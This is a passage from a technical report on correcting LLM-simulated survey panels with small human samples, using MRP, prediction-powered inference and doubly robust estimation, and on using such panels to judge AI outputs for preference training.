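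MRP can still estimate the answers of women over 70 when the sample has none, because it estimates the effect of age from men over 70 and the effect of sex from younger women.

### The panel with its bias removed

The other registered method measures the panel's error where there are real respondents and assumes the pattern continues where there are none. (Prediction-powered inference applies a similar idea more generally.) Kim fitted a straight line relating the panel's error to age and subtracted the fitted error from every cell. If the panel is 4 points too high for people in their fifties and 8 points too high for people in their sixties, the line gives 12 points for those over 70, and the simulated 78% becomes 66%.

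With 50 respondents and the same EXAONE panel, this reduced the error for missing cells from 14.4 to 9.5 points. But 50 respondents spread over 13 cells is fewer than four per cell, so the line is a noisy estimate, and subtracting it adds noise to the result. Whether the correction helps depends on how much bias there is to remove. When Kim applied the same correction to the previous year's figures, the error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points with 100 respondents. The correction did not reduce the error until there were 800 respondents, when it fell to 3.3 points.

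The table compares the methods on missing cells. The figures for the last three methods come partly from adding or subtracting the differences that Kim reports.

| Method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE panel as a prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| EXAONE panel, corrected | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| MRP with a stronger model | 9.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
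| MRP with the EXAONE panel as a predictor | 10.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| MRP with the Gemini panel as a predictor | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Kim's central prediction was that the panel would beat both MRP and beta-binomial shrinkage on missing cells. Of the 40 registered comparisons, the panel won 10 and lost 22, and 8 had no winner. All ten wins were against beta-binomial shrinkage, which has no predictors and can do little more than give an empty cell the overall average.

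The corrected panel did best against MRP with 50 respondents, when its error was 1.6 points lower on average and it was more accurate in 92.5% of the rounds. This does not count as a win under the registered rule, but the results still suggest a difference. By 400 respondents, MRP was clearly more accurate.

### The panel as a predictor inside MRP

After seeing these results, Kim tried putting the panel's figures inside the MRP model as one more predictor:

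logit(p_j) = α + β × sex_j + α_age + λ × (s_j − s̄)

Here s_j is the panel's figure for cell j on the logit scale, and s̄ is the average of s_j over all cells. The model estimates the coefficient λ from cells that have real respondents. If λ is zero, the model is ordinary MRP.

The formula shows why a badly biased panel can still be useful. Real respondents set the overall level through α, so a panel that is too high by the same amount for everyone on the logit scale does no harm. The coefficient λ then rescales the differences between cells. Suppose the panel gives 50% for one cell and 88% for another, a gap of 2 on the logit scale, and it typically exaggerates gaps twofold. The model will estimate a λ of about 0.5, so the panel will contribute a gap of 1, equivalent to a move from 50% to 73%. The panel also helps with cells that have no real respondents, because it provides a figure for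 them and the model has learned from the other cells how heavily to weight it.

Neither of the registered methods does this. The prior uses the panel's figure unadjusted in a cell with no respondents. The correction subtracts a straight line but leaves the panel's other differences at full size. It also makes no direct use of a cell's own respondents, so its error levelled off even in cells that had many.

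Adding Gemini's panel as a predictor reduced MRP's error on missing cells by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and by 0.9 with 800, and the improvement was stable across the rounds at every sample size. Adding EXAONE's panel reduced the error by less than a point, and that improvement was stable only with 50 or 100 respondents. Gemini's panel therefore helped more than EXAONE's, although it had been the worse of the two when Kim used it with a correction. A panel can be wrong about levels and still have a useful pattern of differences. In cells that did have respondents, Gemini's panel gave a stable improvement only with samples of 50.

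Kim built this version after the tournament, so it needs a new test on other data. As a safeguard, Kim ran simulations before using any real data to choose a prior that keeps λ fairly close to zero unless the respondents' answers support a larger value. With this prior, a useless panel would add only 0.1 to 0.3 points of error. Kim also built a stronger version of MRP without any simulated data, which links neighbouring age bands and lets the difference between the sexes vary with age. With 50 respondents, these changes alone reduced the error on missing cells from 11.1 to 9.9 points. The EXAONE version was no better than this stronger MRP. The Gemini version was better by 1.5 points with 50 respondents and by 0.5 with 800, though the gain with 800 narrowly failed the stability test. The panel therefore improved on the stronger MRP with only one of the two language models, and a researcher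 couldn't have known in advance which one.

### Intervals and worst cases

None of the methods had reliable intervals. Across all eight questions, MRP's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. This coverage got worse as the sample grew because the intervals narrowed while the errors built into the model stayed the same. When Kim used 2024 respondents to estimate 2025 figures, coverage fell from 69% to 52%. Coverage was also poor for services that almost everyone or almost no one uses, where MRP's was 68% with 100 respondents.

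When the panel was used as a prior, coverage depended heavily on the language model. In the first condition, it was 85–91% with EXAONE and 62–79% with Gemini. Coverage was still too low, at 80–89%, when the panel was added to MRP as a predictor. Kim acknowledges that the MRP model used unweighted counts while the true values were weighted. The two differed by 2 points on average, which may explain part of the shortfall.

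On missing cells, the panel as a prior had the highest average error of any method, but it came third with samples of 50 and 100 when Kim ranked the methods by their single worst cell. Its worst error was 42 points, compared with nearly 50 for MRP. MRP sometimes extrapolates wildly from a tiny sample, whereas the panel's figure stays fixed. Kim warns against treating this as a guarantee, because a panel that happened to be 50 points wrong for a group would stay 50 points wrong. Average error alone is still the wrong measure for an AI developer who wants to avoid failing any one group badly, though an error of 42 points is also too large to tolerate.

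### People the persona source leaves out

The Nemotron persona set includes nobody under 19, but the survey's youngest band covers ages 10 to 19. All the simulated people in that band were therefore 19, compared with only 15.5% of the real people in it.

As expected, EXAONE's figures for teenagers were closer to those of real 19-year-olds (7.5 points off) than to those of respondents aged 18 and under (12.9 points off). The 7.5-point figure is rough because there were only 75 real 19-year-olds. Reweighting can't fix the error for younger respondents, because changing how much 19-year-olds count doesn't supply the answers of 12-year-olds.

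Kim had not noticed the problem when registering the study, so the main test included two cells that the panel could not represent. Excluding them increased the corrected panel's advantage over MRP with 50 respondents from 1.6 to 2.5 points, which met the registered rule. Replacing the registered MRP with the stronger one reduced the advantage to 1.0 point, which no longer met the rule. With either MRP, the advantage was gone by 100 respondents.

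This kind of gap is easy to find before a study starts, since a persona set's documentation normally gives its age range. Other gaps may be harder to see. For example, a set could include the right number of people from a small religious community and still describe them all as outsiders do.

### The earlier study of the same panel

The tournament was partly a test of Kim's own earlier work. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) had compared the same panel with the same survey but had not included MRP. Before any correction, the average error over the 14 cells and eight questions was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Giving every cell the overall rate would have produced an error of 11.6 points, so the panel's differences between groups were less accurate than assuming no differences.

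Much of Gemini's error came from exaggerating the link between youth and technology. It underestimated video streaming among Koreans in their sixties by 64 points. Question wording also had a large effect. The survey asks about short videos as a kind of "OTT" service, a term Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named apps such as TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's personas who said they watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%. In a separate experiment, putting the questions in random order raised that share from 33% to 60%. No real respondents answered the altered questionnaires, so it is unclear how much people's answers would have changed.

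Kim and Cho then corrected the panel using 2,598 real respondents, which cut the error to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE. Direct estimates from the same 2,598 people had a lower error of 3.6 points. The corrected panel did better than partial pooling of the real answers only with small samples. With about 80 respondents, its advantage was 1.4 points for Gemini and 2.3 for EXAONE. The advantage disappeared somewhere between 250 and 430 respondents for Gemini and between 430 and 860 for EXAONE.

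The earlier study had also found that the corrected panel did better on missing cells, with an error of about 6 points, compared with 8.6 for a regression on age and sex. Most of that advantage disappeared in the tournament because MRP was much more accurate than that regression.

However, the tournament favoured MRP by correcting the panel with a straight line. Kim and Cho used the data to select the shape of the correction, which was usually a curve. In their study, a straight line left an error of 9.6 points on missing cells for Gemini and 7.7 for EXAONE, compared with 6.2 and 5.7 for the selected shape. Those results needed far more respondents than the tournament allowed, and a curve is harder to estimate from 50 people. Still, the tournament probably understates what a well-corrected panel can do with a few hundred respondents. Repeating it with a curved correction would show by how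 much.

Corrections also went out of date. When Kim and Cho applied a correction learned from the 2024 survey to a panel for 2025, the error was 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE. Using the 2024 survey figures unchanged gave an error of only 6.7 points. Generative AI use in Korea had more than doubled in that year, from 14% to 32%. Preferences about AI systems could change just as quickly, and a developer would then need new human answers to update the correction.

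### How far the Korean results reach

The evidence comes from one survey in one country, with 14 cells and eight questions about which services people use, none about values or preferences. Media use depends strongly on age, which is one of the two traits in Kim's MRP model, so the model had good predictors. Weaker predictors would make MRP less accurate, as Buttice and Highton found, but they seem to hurt simulated panels too, so it is hard to say which method would then do relatively better.

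Kim also removed only one cell at a time. When women over 70 were missing, men over 70 were still in the sample. If both had been missing, the registered MRP model would have had no information about that age band and would have predicted that it resembles the average of all ages. The stronger version would have based its prediction on people in their sixties. Many groups that matter for pluralistic alignment are missing in this more complete way. If a survey reaches no members of a small religious community, there may be no closely related cell to borrow from, and a language model trained on text about the community might supply information that MRP can't infer. Simulation has the most to offer in this case, but nobody has tested it against MRP there.

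Kim proposes that anyone who claims an outside source improves survey estimates should test it on groups with no respondents and over a range of sample sizes. This seems a sensible minimum for simulated panels. A study of 100 respondents that included every group would have found that the prior's error was 7.8 points, slightly lower than the corrected panel's, and missed that the prior gains no information about groups with no respondents.

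### Simulated answers put through MRP

Kim fitted MRP to real answers and used the panel to help. Another approach is to apply MRP to simulated answers as if they were survey responses. Gordon, Petrova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do richer personas improve LLM survey simulation?* They surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics, simulated the same people, and applied the same MRP steps to both sets of answers.

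MRP did not remove the simulation's remaining error. According to Research Live, asking the model for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice helped most, cutting the error by 35–48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people would have been.

This is unsurprising, because poststratification cannot correct wrong estimates within cells. The personas were copied from a politically representative sample, so their mix needed little reweighting. The regression step could not help either, because it pooled simulated answers with other simulated answers.

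Weighting can even make the overall estimate worse because, as Hou and Wang point out, errors in a panel's makeup can offset errors in its answers. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another, equally large group support a policy, and a panel overestimates support by 10 points in both. If three-quarters of the panel belongs to the first group, its overall estimate is 55%, which is 5 points above the true 50%. Weighting the groups equally raises the estimate to 60% and doubles the error.

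Gordon and colleagues also found that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. This can happen because a simulation that gives everyone the majority view identifies the most popular answer correctly but overstates its share. Such a simulation could be adequate for choosing between two finished AI systems but useless for estimating how many people disagree with the choice.

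All the named researchers quoted by Research Live work for Prolific, a company that supplies human participants for research. Prolific says it has long argued that "you need real, engaged humans to get accurate data". The company benefits from results like these, which is a reason to replicate the error figures. That interest matters less for the finding about MRP, which follows from how weighting works.

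### Language models that read what real people write

A language model can also supply data about real people for MRP. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) collected Twitter users' posts from before the 2020 US presidential election. A language model read each user's posts and profile and inferred the person's age, sex, income, other traits and voting intention. These inferences agreed with those of human raters. Cerina and Duch then applied MRP to the resulting table as if it were a survey, and their state estimates were about as accurate as the polling averages published by FiveThirtyEight.

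Cerina and Duch had to change MRP because someone who searches for posts about a candidate will find too many of that candidate's supporters. A person's chance of being in the sample then depends on whom they support, which is what the researcher wants to estimate. Weighting by age or income doesn't correct for this, so Cerina and Duch added a term to the model that does. One weakness of their test is that a language model available in 2023 may have learned the 2020 result in training.

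*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) avoided that problem by polling the 2024 election with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. The final poll used about 1,050 users of X (formerly Twitter) and ended ten days before the vote. It identified the winner in 50 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada, whereas repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45. But the typical error in the margin between the parties was 7.3 points across all states and about 3 points in the seven closest ones, and only 61% of the results fell inside the poll's 90% intervals. The poll also missed the movement of Hispanic voters toward the Republicans, and it benefited from an MRP model that included each state's 2020 result.

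The language model here acts as an interviewer or a coder, and the opinions come from real people. If women over 70 change their minds and post about it, the estimate can change. The posts also give each cell a number of real respondents, so partial pooling can work as intended and a researcher can estimate how much groups differ from their predictions. MRP cannot detect a consistent misreading by the language model. If the model labels older users as more conservative than they are, every figure for older people will be off. Cerina used a statistical model that smooths out extreme differences between groups, partly because language models tend to rely on stereotypes. Researchers could measure this error by asking some of the same users for their views directly.

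The method also requires people to have written something relevant. Many Americans post about elections, but few have described how they want an AI system to respond to them when they are grieving.

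## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A small sample of real people is enough to estimate a simulated panel's error, which researchers can then subtract. Statisticians call this rectification. Kim's tournament used one version, a line fitted to the panel's errors across age bands. A simpler and more widely used version, prediction-powered inference, corrects a single average.

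### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of American adults would prefer the religious reply to the grieving user.

1. She simulates answers for 10,000 census profiles, and 62% prefer the religious reply.
2. She asks a random sample of 200 real adults, and 50% prefer it.
3. She simulates the same 200 people from their profiles, and 58% prefer it. The simulation is therefore about 8 points too high.
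4. She subtracts the 8 points from 62% and gets 54%.

The result is 4 points above the human sample's 50%. The simulation gave 58% for the 200 people but 62% for the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to include too few of the people likely to want a religious reply. The method adds this difference to the human result. It can therefore improve on the human sample only if the simulation correctly predicts which people are more likely to want the religious reply.

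In symbols, f is a simulated answer and y a real one, each 1 for the religious reply and 0 for the other. There are N profiles and n real people:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first sum runs over the profiles and the second over the real people. With 10,000 profiles, the first part of the variance is tiny. The second part depends on how much the simulation's errors vary from person to person, so an error that is the same for everyone adds nothing to it.

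The variance of the real answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the simulation predicts 83% of the individual answers correctly, the variance of the errors is 0.16, and the corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of about 300 people. If it predicts 69% correctly, the variance of the errors is 0.30, and the estimate is only as precise as a survey of about 165, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the simulation. In this example, a simulation has to get about 74% of the answers right before it helps.

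### Choosing how much weight to give the simulation

A later version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for the population − simulated average for the sample)

With λ = 0 the researcher uses only the human answers, and with λ = 1 she applies the full correction. The variance is smallest at

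λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f)

or at the nearest end of the range if this falls outside it. She estimates λ from the same real people. In the example, the results are:

| | Better simulation | Worse simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers predicted correctly | 83% | 69% |
| Variance of the errors | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| What 200 people are worth with λ = 1 | About 300 | About 165 |
| Best λ | 0.68 | 0.40 |
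| What 200 people are worth with the best λ | About 360 | About 235 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) explain in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that the full correction makes an estimate less precise whenever the covariance is below half of Var(f). This is common in practice. In a dataset that pairs more than 2,000 Americans with individual GPT-4o simulations, the full correction failed to reduce the variance for 58 of the 68 questions they examined, and the best λ was zero for 26 of the 68. The best λ was also zero for 40 of the 133 political questions they simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These included the 2024 presidential vote and most of the questions about Gaza, on which the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

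A simulation that gives every person the population's average rating is accurate on average but useless for this purpose, because it can't show when a sample contains unusual people.

With the best λ and a large number of profiles, answers from n people give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without the simulation, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. In the European comparison described earlier, the better model's correlation with individuals was 0.28, which makes 200 people equivalent to about 217. Even the best possible predictor working from the same personas would have a correlation of only about 0.44, making 200 people equivalent to about 250. The method can't do much better without information about people that the personas lack.

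Researchers can use the same calculation to plan a study. For a typical error of 2 points on an evenly divided question, they need 625 people without a simulation and 576 with one whose correlation is 0.28. Broska and colleagues (2025) call this kind of study a mixed-subjects design. They treat the model's predictions as potentially informative observations alongside those of human subjects, and calculate the best mix of the two.

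### How much of the improvement comes from the people

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three survey questions: how many calories people had eaten in a day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models.

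Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the true averages by 35–86%. With 100 human answers and a tuned λ, the errors fell to 3–5%. With λ fixed at 1, the errors were 7–19%, and the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

The fall to 3–5% is little evidence of the simulations' quality, because the average of 100 randomly chosen people is also unbiased. The tuned λ averaged about 0.15 for the diet question and 0.30 and 0.05 for the other two, so the corrected estimates depended mostly on the human answers. A fairer measure is the gain in precision over using those 100 people's answers alone. This gain averaged between 1% and 7%, depending on the simulation method, and the largest for any question was 14%.

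Tigre and Souto (2026) report in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that their first correction, from earlier work, seemed to remove 83–99% of a simulated panel's error. They later noticed that the correction term cancelled out of the formula. The estimates were good because they consisted mainly of the average of the real answers. Anyone who proposes a correction should therefore compare its estimates with those from the human sample alone, as well as with those from the uncorrected simulation.

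### Training on the human sample or correcting with it

A researcher can also use human answers to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on those answers. This could make the simulation better at telling people apart, but it leaves fewer answers for measuring the remaining error. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the diet question between the two uses. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but more biased, and the results less consistent. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, although the best split will probably differ for other questions and models.

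The people whose answers are used to fine-tune a model can't also be used to correct its simulated answers. The model may memorise their answers, in which case it makes no errors on them and the researcher measures no bias. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a South Korean survey in May 2020, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, on a four-point scale. A pilot sample of 74 people served for both fine-tuning and correction. For everyone else, one fine-tuned model gave the false claims an average rating of 1.57. Correction raised this only to 1.58, compared with a real average of 2.04.

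Choi and colleagues also corrected four simulations that used only prompting. The table shows the ones with the largest and smallest bias.

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| Largest bias, before correction | 1.77 | 3.45 |
| Largest bias, after correction | 2.12 | 3.08 |
| Smallest bias, before correction | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Smallest bias, after correction | 2.11 | 3.07 |

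The correction helped the poor simulation but made the good one worse. All four ended up with almost the same figures, 2.11 or 2.12 for false claims and 3.07 to 3.09 for true ones. These figures were probably close to the pilot's averages, which would reflect anything unusual about its 74 participants.

Partial pooling could have kept more of the good simulation's estimate, but it would have introduced some bias. Choosing how much weight to give the simulation would also have required real answers to many questions or from many groups.

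### Corrections that help the total and harm a group

Prediction-powered inference corrects the population average, but applying the same correction to every group can make the estimates for some groups worse. Suppose a simulation is 12 points too high for men and 2 points too high for women, in a population with equal numbers of each. The average error is 7 points. Subtracting 7 from both estimates corrects the average and reduces the error for men to 5 points, but the estimate for women is now 5 points too low instead of 2 points too high.

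Krsteski and colleagues found this pattern in the diet survey. They applied one overall correction to all of a fine-tuned model's answers and checked the error in seven groups. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, and it also fell for the three racial and two income groups. For women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The simulation had been more accurate for women, so a correction based on the average did not suit them.

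Fine-tuning can also work better for some groups than others. In the Korean survey, Choi and colleagues compared real and simulated data on how 12 traits were related to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. For their best simulator, the agreement was 0.85 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 among conservatives. The estimate for conservatives is uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.65, and it comes from a single pilot and a single training run. The pilot may partly explain the lower agreement, because it included only about 11 conservatives if its political mix matched everyone else's.

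Measuring and correcting the error separately for each group is valid, but it brings back the sparse cell problem. With a correlation of 0.28, the 40 women over 70 would give about as much precision as 43, and their interval of 45% to 75% would shrink by only about half a point at each end. To do much better, a researcher has to use information from other groups, for example by including the panel as a predictor in MRP.

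### Dividing respondents among questions

A survey need not ask every question of the same number of people. Let V be the variance that remains in the answers to a question after the best use of the simulation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that if all questions are equally important and cost the same, the total squared error is smallest when the number of respondents for each question is proportional to √V.

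Suppose V is 0.04 for one question and 0.16 for another, and the budget allows 300 answers. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first question should get 100 answers and the second 200. The variances of the two estimates then add up to 0.0012, about 10% less than with 150 answers each.

V depends on human answers nobody has collected yet, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a simple model to predict it from a question's wording, using older questions with both human and simulated answers. On held-out questions, their full method reduced the average squared error by 11.4% in the first dataset and 10.5% in the political one, compared with dividing respondents equally and using no simulated answers. The correction alone accounted for only 3.6% and 1.5%, and the rest came from dividing the respondents better.

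Part of that gain probably has little to do with language models. Where a simulation adds almost nothing, V is close to the variance of the human answers. Survey statisticians have long assigned more respondents where people disagree more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method does better than this older rule. However, the simulations in their first dataset reduced the variance by only 4.1% on average, so most of the differences in V must come from how much people disagree.

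A developer who wants to know what people think of AI replies may have no archive of similar questions to learn from. The developer can estimate V from a pilot instead, but this uses much of the budget. With a budget of 2,000 answers for 68 questions, a pilot of 10 people per question made the final estimates 4.6% worse than an equal split would have, even though the pilot answers counted toward the result. A pilot of 20 people per question reduced the error by 8.7% but used two-thirds of the budget.

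The same reasoning applies to groups, but the square-root rule minimises total error, which leaves a larger error in groups where V is high. If a developer wants every group's estimate to be equally precise, the number of respondents should be proportional to V itself, which gives 60 and 240 respondents in the example.

### The wrong people or the wrong answers

According to Tigre and Souto, a simulated panel can miss its target because it contains the wrong mix of people (covariate shift) or because it gives the wrong answers for people of a given kind (concept shift).

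Suppose 40% of a population has degrees, and 40% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates prefer the religious reply, so 58% prefer it overall. In the simulated panel, 60% have degrees, and 30% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates prefer that reply, for a total of 42%. Of the 16-point gap, 6 points come from the wrong education mix and 10 from wrong answers. Reweighting the panel to the true education mix raises its total to 48% but can't remove the other 10 points.

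Tigre and Souto analysed simulated versions of real American survey participants. The simulated profiles matched the real ones by design, and wrong answers accounted for about 97% of the error. When Tigre and Souto used the same panel to estimate the views of young Democrats, the wrong mix of profiles accounted for 35% of the error.

The human sample can also have the wrong mix. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the real respondents are a random sample of the target population, but many people who receive a survey don't answer it. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 women over 70, half of whom attend church:

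| | Attend church | Do not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 100 | 250 |
| Truly prefer the religious reply | 80% | 40% |
| Simulated figure | 60% | 50% |

The true figure for all 1,000 women is 60%, and the simulation gives 55%. The simulation is 20 points too low for churchgoers and 10 points too high for the others. Because most of the respondents don't attend church, the simulation is on average about 1.4 points too high among them, so prediction-powered inference lowers the estimate to 54%, further from the true figure.

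A doubly robust correction avoids this by giving more weight to the errors of people who were unlikely to answer:

estimate = (1/M) Σ [m + (R/π)(y − m)]

The sum runs over all M people invited. For each person, m is a predicted answer, R is 1 if she answered and 0 if not, and π is her estimated chance of answering. A fifth of the churchgoers answered, so the error for each one who did counts five times. Half of the others answered, so each of their errors counts twice. The average correction is now +5 points, which brings the estimate to the true 60%.

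The method is doubly robust, meaning that its estimate is right, apart from sampling error, if either the predicted answers or the assumed chances of answering are right. In the example, the predictions were wrong but the chances of answering were right. If the researcher had wrongly assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer, but had predicted 80% and 40%, the average error within each group would have been zero and the estimate would still have been 60%. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Assuming equal chances and using the original predictions gives 54%, the same as prediction-powered inference.

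In Tigre and Souto's simulations, the estimates had little bias when either part was right. The intervals were less reliable. When only the predicted answers were right, 95% intervals contained the true value 88–94% of the time.

### When non-response depends on the answer

Like MRP, a doubly robust correction assumes that people who answer have the same opinions as people with the same recorded traits who don't. Suppose instead that churchgoers who want the religious reply are more suspicious of a survey about AI, so only 60 of the 400 who want it answer, compared with 40 of the 100 who don't. The researcher still sees 100 answers from 500 churchgoers, but now 60% of them want the religious reply instead of 80%. Her corrected estimate for all 1,000 women is 50%, which is ten points too low. Its 95% interval of about 6 points on each side excludes the true value, and she couldn't detect the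 problem from her data.

Tigre and Souto tested this by hiding some of the real answers in two existing datasets and trying to recover the overall average. The intervals contained the true average about 95–97% of the time when the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded traits, but 0–4% of the time when it depended on the answer itself. Estimates of feelings toward the two main American parties were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers created this non-response themselves, the test does not show how often real surveys have the problem. Surveys about AI could plausibly have it, because people who dislike AI may be less willing to help improve it.

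### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto turn these distinctions into a rule with three outcomes. A researcher can trust a simulated panel for a particular task, correct it, or walk away and collect better human data. The rule uses three checks, with the cheapest first:

| Check | Carry on | Be cautious | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel's information left after reweighting it to the target population | Above 10% | 1–10% | Below 1% |
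| Lowest correlation between different models' rankings of the groups | Above 0.8 | 0.5–0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Slope when real answers are regressed on simulated ones within each group | 0.5–1.5 | Outside that range | Opposite sign to the overall slope |

The first two checks need no human answers to the question, and they can only rule a panel out. To trust a panel, the researcher needs real answers from the groups she cares about, and to correct it she also needs a record of everyone she invited, with their traits, their simulated answers and whether they responded. Many commercial samples lack this record, so the doubly robust correction can't be used with them.

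Requiring human evidence before trusting a panel is sensible, but the checks are weaker than they look. A constant error doesn't affect a slope, so a panel that rates everything 20 points too high could have a perfect slope of 1. An additional check that compares the overall distributions of answers could catch this, but it isn't one of the three that decide the outcome. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because they can share biases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B, an open-weight model, gave the same ranking of three political groups by the groups' warmth toward the Democratic Party, but their scores for Democrats were 90, 84 and 55, compared with 73 among real people.

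Tigre and Souto call the thresholds operational defaults and have not validated them. They also apply the thresholds inconsistently. In one example they give up on a group with a slope of 0.48, but elsewhere they treat a group with slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 as a candidate for correction. A developer would do better to decide in advance how much error she can tolerate and then measure the error directly.

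Even a justified decision to trust a panel applies to only one kind of question, one population and one version of the model and prompt. GPT-4.1-mini simulations of the same people had a correlation of 0.86 with their real decisions about buying groceries, but only 0.39 with their answers to a well-known reasoning puzzle.

### One question, many questions and missing groups

For a single question, prediction-powered inference guarantees that if the researcher repeated her survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share, even if the simulation were very bad. The guarantee requires a random sample of people whose answers were not used for training, and it holds only approximately when the sample is small. If the survey divides its respondents badly among questions, some intervals will be wider but still valid.

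Huang and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, for questions that no real person has answered. As described earlier, an interval based on too many simulated answers narrows around the wrong value. Their method finds a safe number of simulated answers from older questions with known human results:

1. For each older question, construct intervals from 1, 2, 3 and more simulated answers, all widened by a fixed factor.
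2. For each number of answers, count how often the interval misses the human average.
3. Choose the largest number for which the share of misses, there and at every smaller number, stays at or below half the target rate. For 95% intervals, that is 2.5%.
4. Use that number of simulated answers for the new question.

The limit is half the target rate because the human averages are uncertain. When an interval misses the true value, the human average is about equally likely to be above or below that value, so the researcher can be sure of noticing only about half the misses.

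The chosen number, divided by the widening factor, also indicates how many people the model is worth. Huang and colleagues compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. They imagine that the model contains a fixed number of real people and passes each question to one of them at random. Asking it 10,000 times reveals the average opinion of those people very precisely, but nothing about anyone else. For a single yes-or-no question, a rough version of this effective human sample size is

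p(1 − p) / gap²

where p is the simulated share and the gap is its distance from the truth. Around 50%, a model that is 10 points off is worth 25 people, and one that is 5 points off is worth 100. Across many questions, those with large errors largely determine the number, because the intervals have to cover nearly all of them. Huang and colleagues found that it varied considerably between models and between subjects.

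This number measures something different from the gain in prediction-powered inference. A simulation that answers at random but with the right overall percentage could replace a very large survey, yet it would add nothing to the answers of 200 real people because it doesn't predict how one person's answer differs from another's.

The guarantee for new questions holds on average over questions drawn at random from the same collection, so the method could still fail on every question about one topic. If 5 of 100 questions were about AI replies, all five intervals could be wrong while 95% of the total were right. If the older questions were all about politics, the guarantee would not apply to questions about AI replies. The guarantee also weakens when there are few older questions. With 200 of them, the theorem guarantees that nominal 95% intervals will contain the true value at least 85% of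 the time.

None of these methods gives a guarantee for a group that nobody sampled. Prediction-powered inference has no measured errors to average for that group. A doubly robust correction requires everyone to have some chance of answering, and it can't reweight answers that don't exist. A researcher can assume that the simulation's error in a missing group resembles its error in similar groups, as Kim did with the line across age bands, but the confidence interval is then only as reliable as that assumption.

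Huang and colleagues' approach could in principle work for groups as well as questions. A researcher would measure the panel's errors in the sampled groups and make the intervals for other groups wide enough to allow for errors of that size. These intervals would have correct coverage on average if the sampled groups were chosen at random. But groups usually go unsampled because they are small, hard to reach or unwilling to take part, and simulations may be less accurate for them than for sampled groups.

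## Experiments with simulated people as judges of AI outputs

A simulated panel that reproduces the results of every survey described so far could still be a poor judge of AI outputs. A survey question is usually a sentence or two with fixed answers. To compare two AI outputs, a simulated person has to read several paragraphs, or a whole conversation, and predict which output the real person would prefer. The length and polish of the replies, and the order in which the model reads them, can affect its judgment. These judgments then become training data, so some errors do much more harm than they would in a survey.

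### How a small error teaches the wrong preference

Suppose 54% of a group prefers reply A and 46% prefers reply B, and a simulator understates support for A by 8 points. That would be an ordinary error in a survey report, but here it reverses the result, because the simulated group prefers B by 54% to 46%.

With 10,000 simulated votes, the 95% interval for A runs only from 45% to 47%, so the mistaken result looks very certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score B 0.16 higher than A, when the group's real preferences would put A ahead by the same amount. A random sample of 200 real members would have a much wider interval, about 7 points on each side, but it would put A ahead about six times out of seven.

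Training also favors outputs that score well, and some of them score well because the judge overrates them. Suppose the simulator's score for each reply is the group's true rating plus an unrelated error that averages zero, and the two vary equally. A comparison of average scores would find no problem. But if training selects the highest-scoring of 100 replies, about half of that reply's apparent advantage will be error, and the error grows with the number of replies. Developers therefore need to know how wrong a simulator is about the outputs it scores highest, as well as its error on typical questions, which survey comparisons measure.

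### PRISM-X: the same people, two years later

The best evidence on simulated judges comes from an experiment that matched them with real people. In 2023, researchers built a dataset called PRISM by asking 1,500 people in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants also gave their demographic details and wrote a few sentences about their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people, from 52 countries, to compare four assistants built on Llama models.

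| Assistant | Information about people's preferences | Estimated chance of being ranked first |
|---|---|---|
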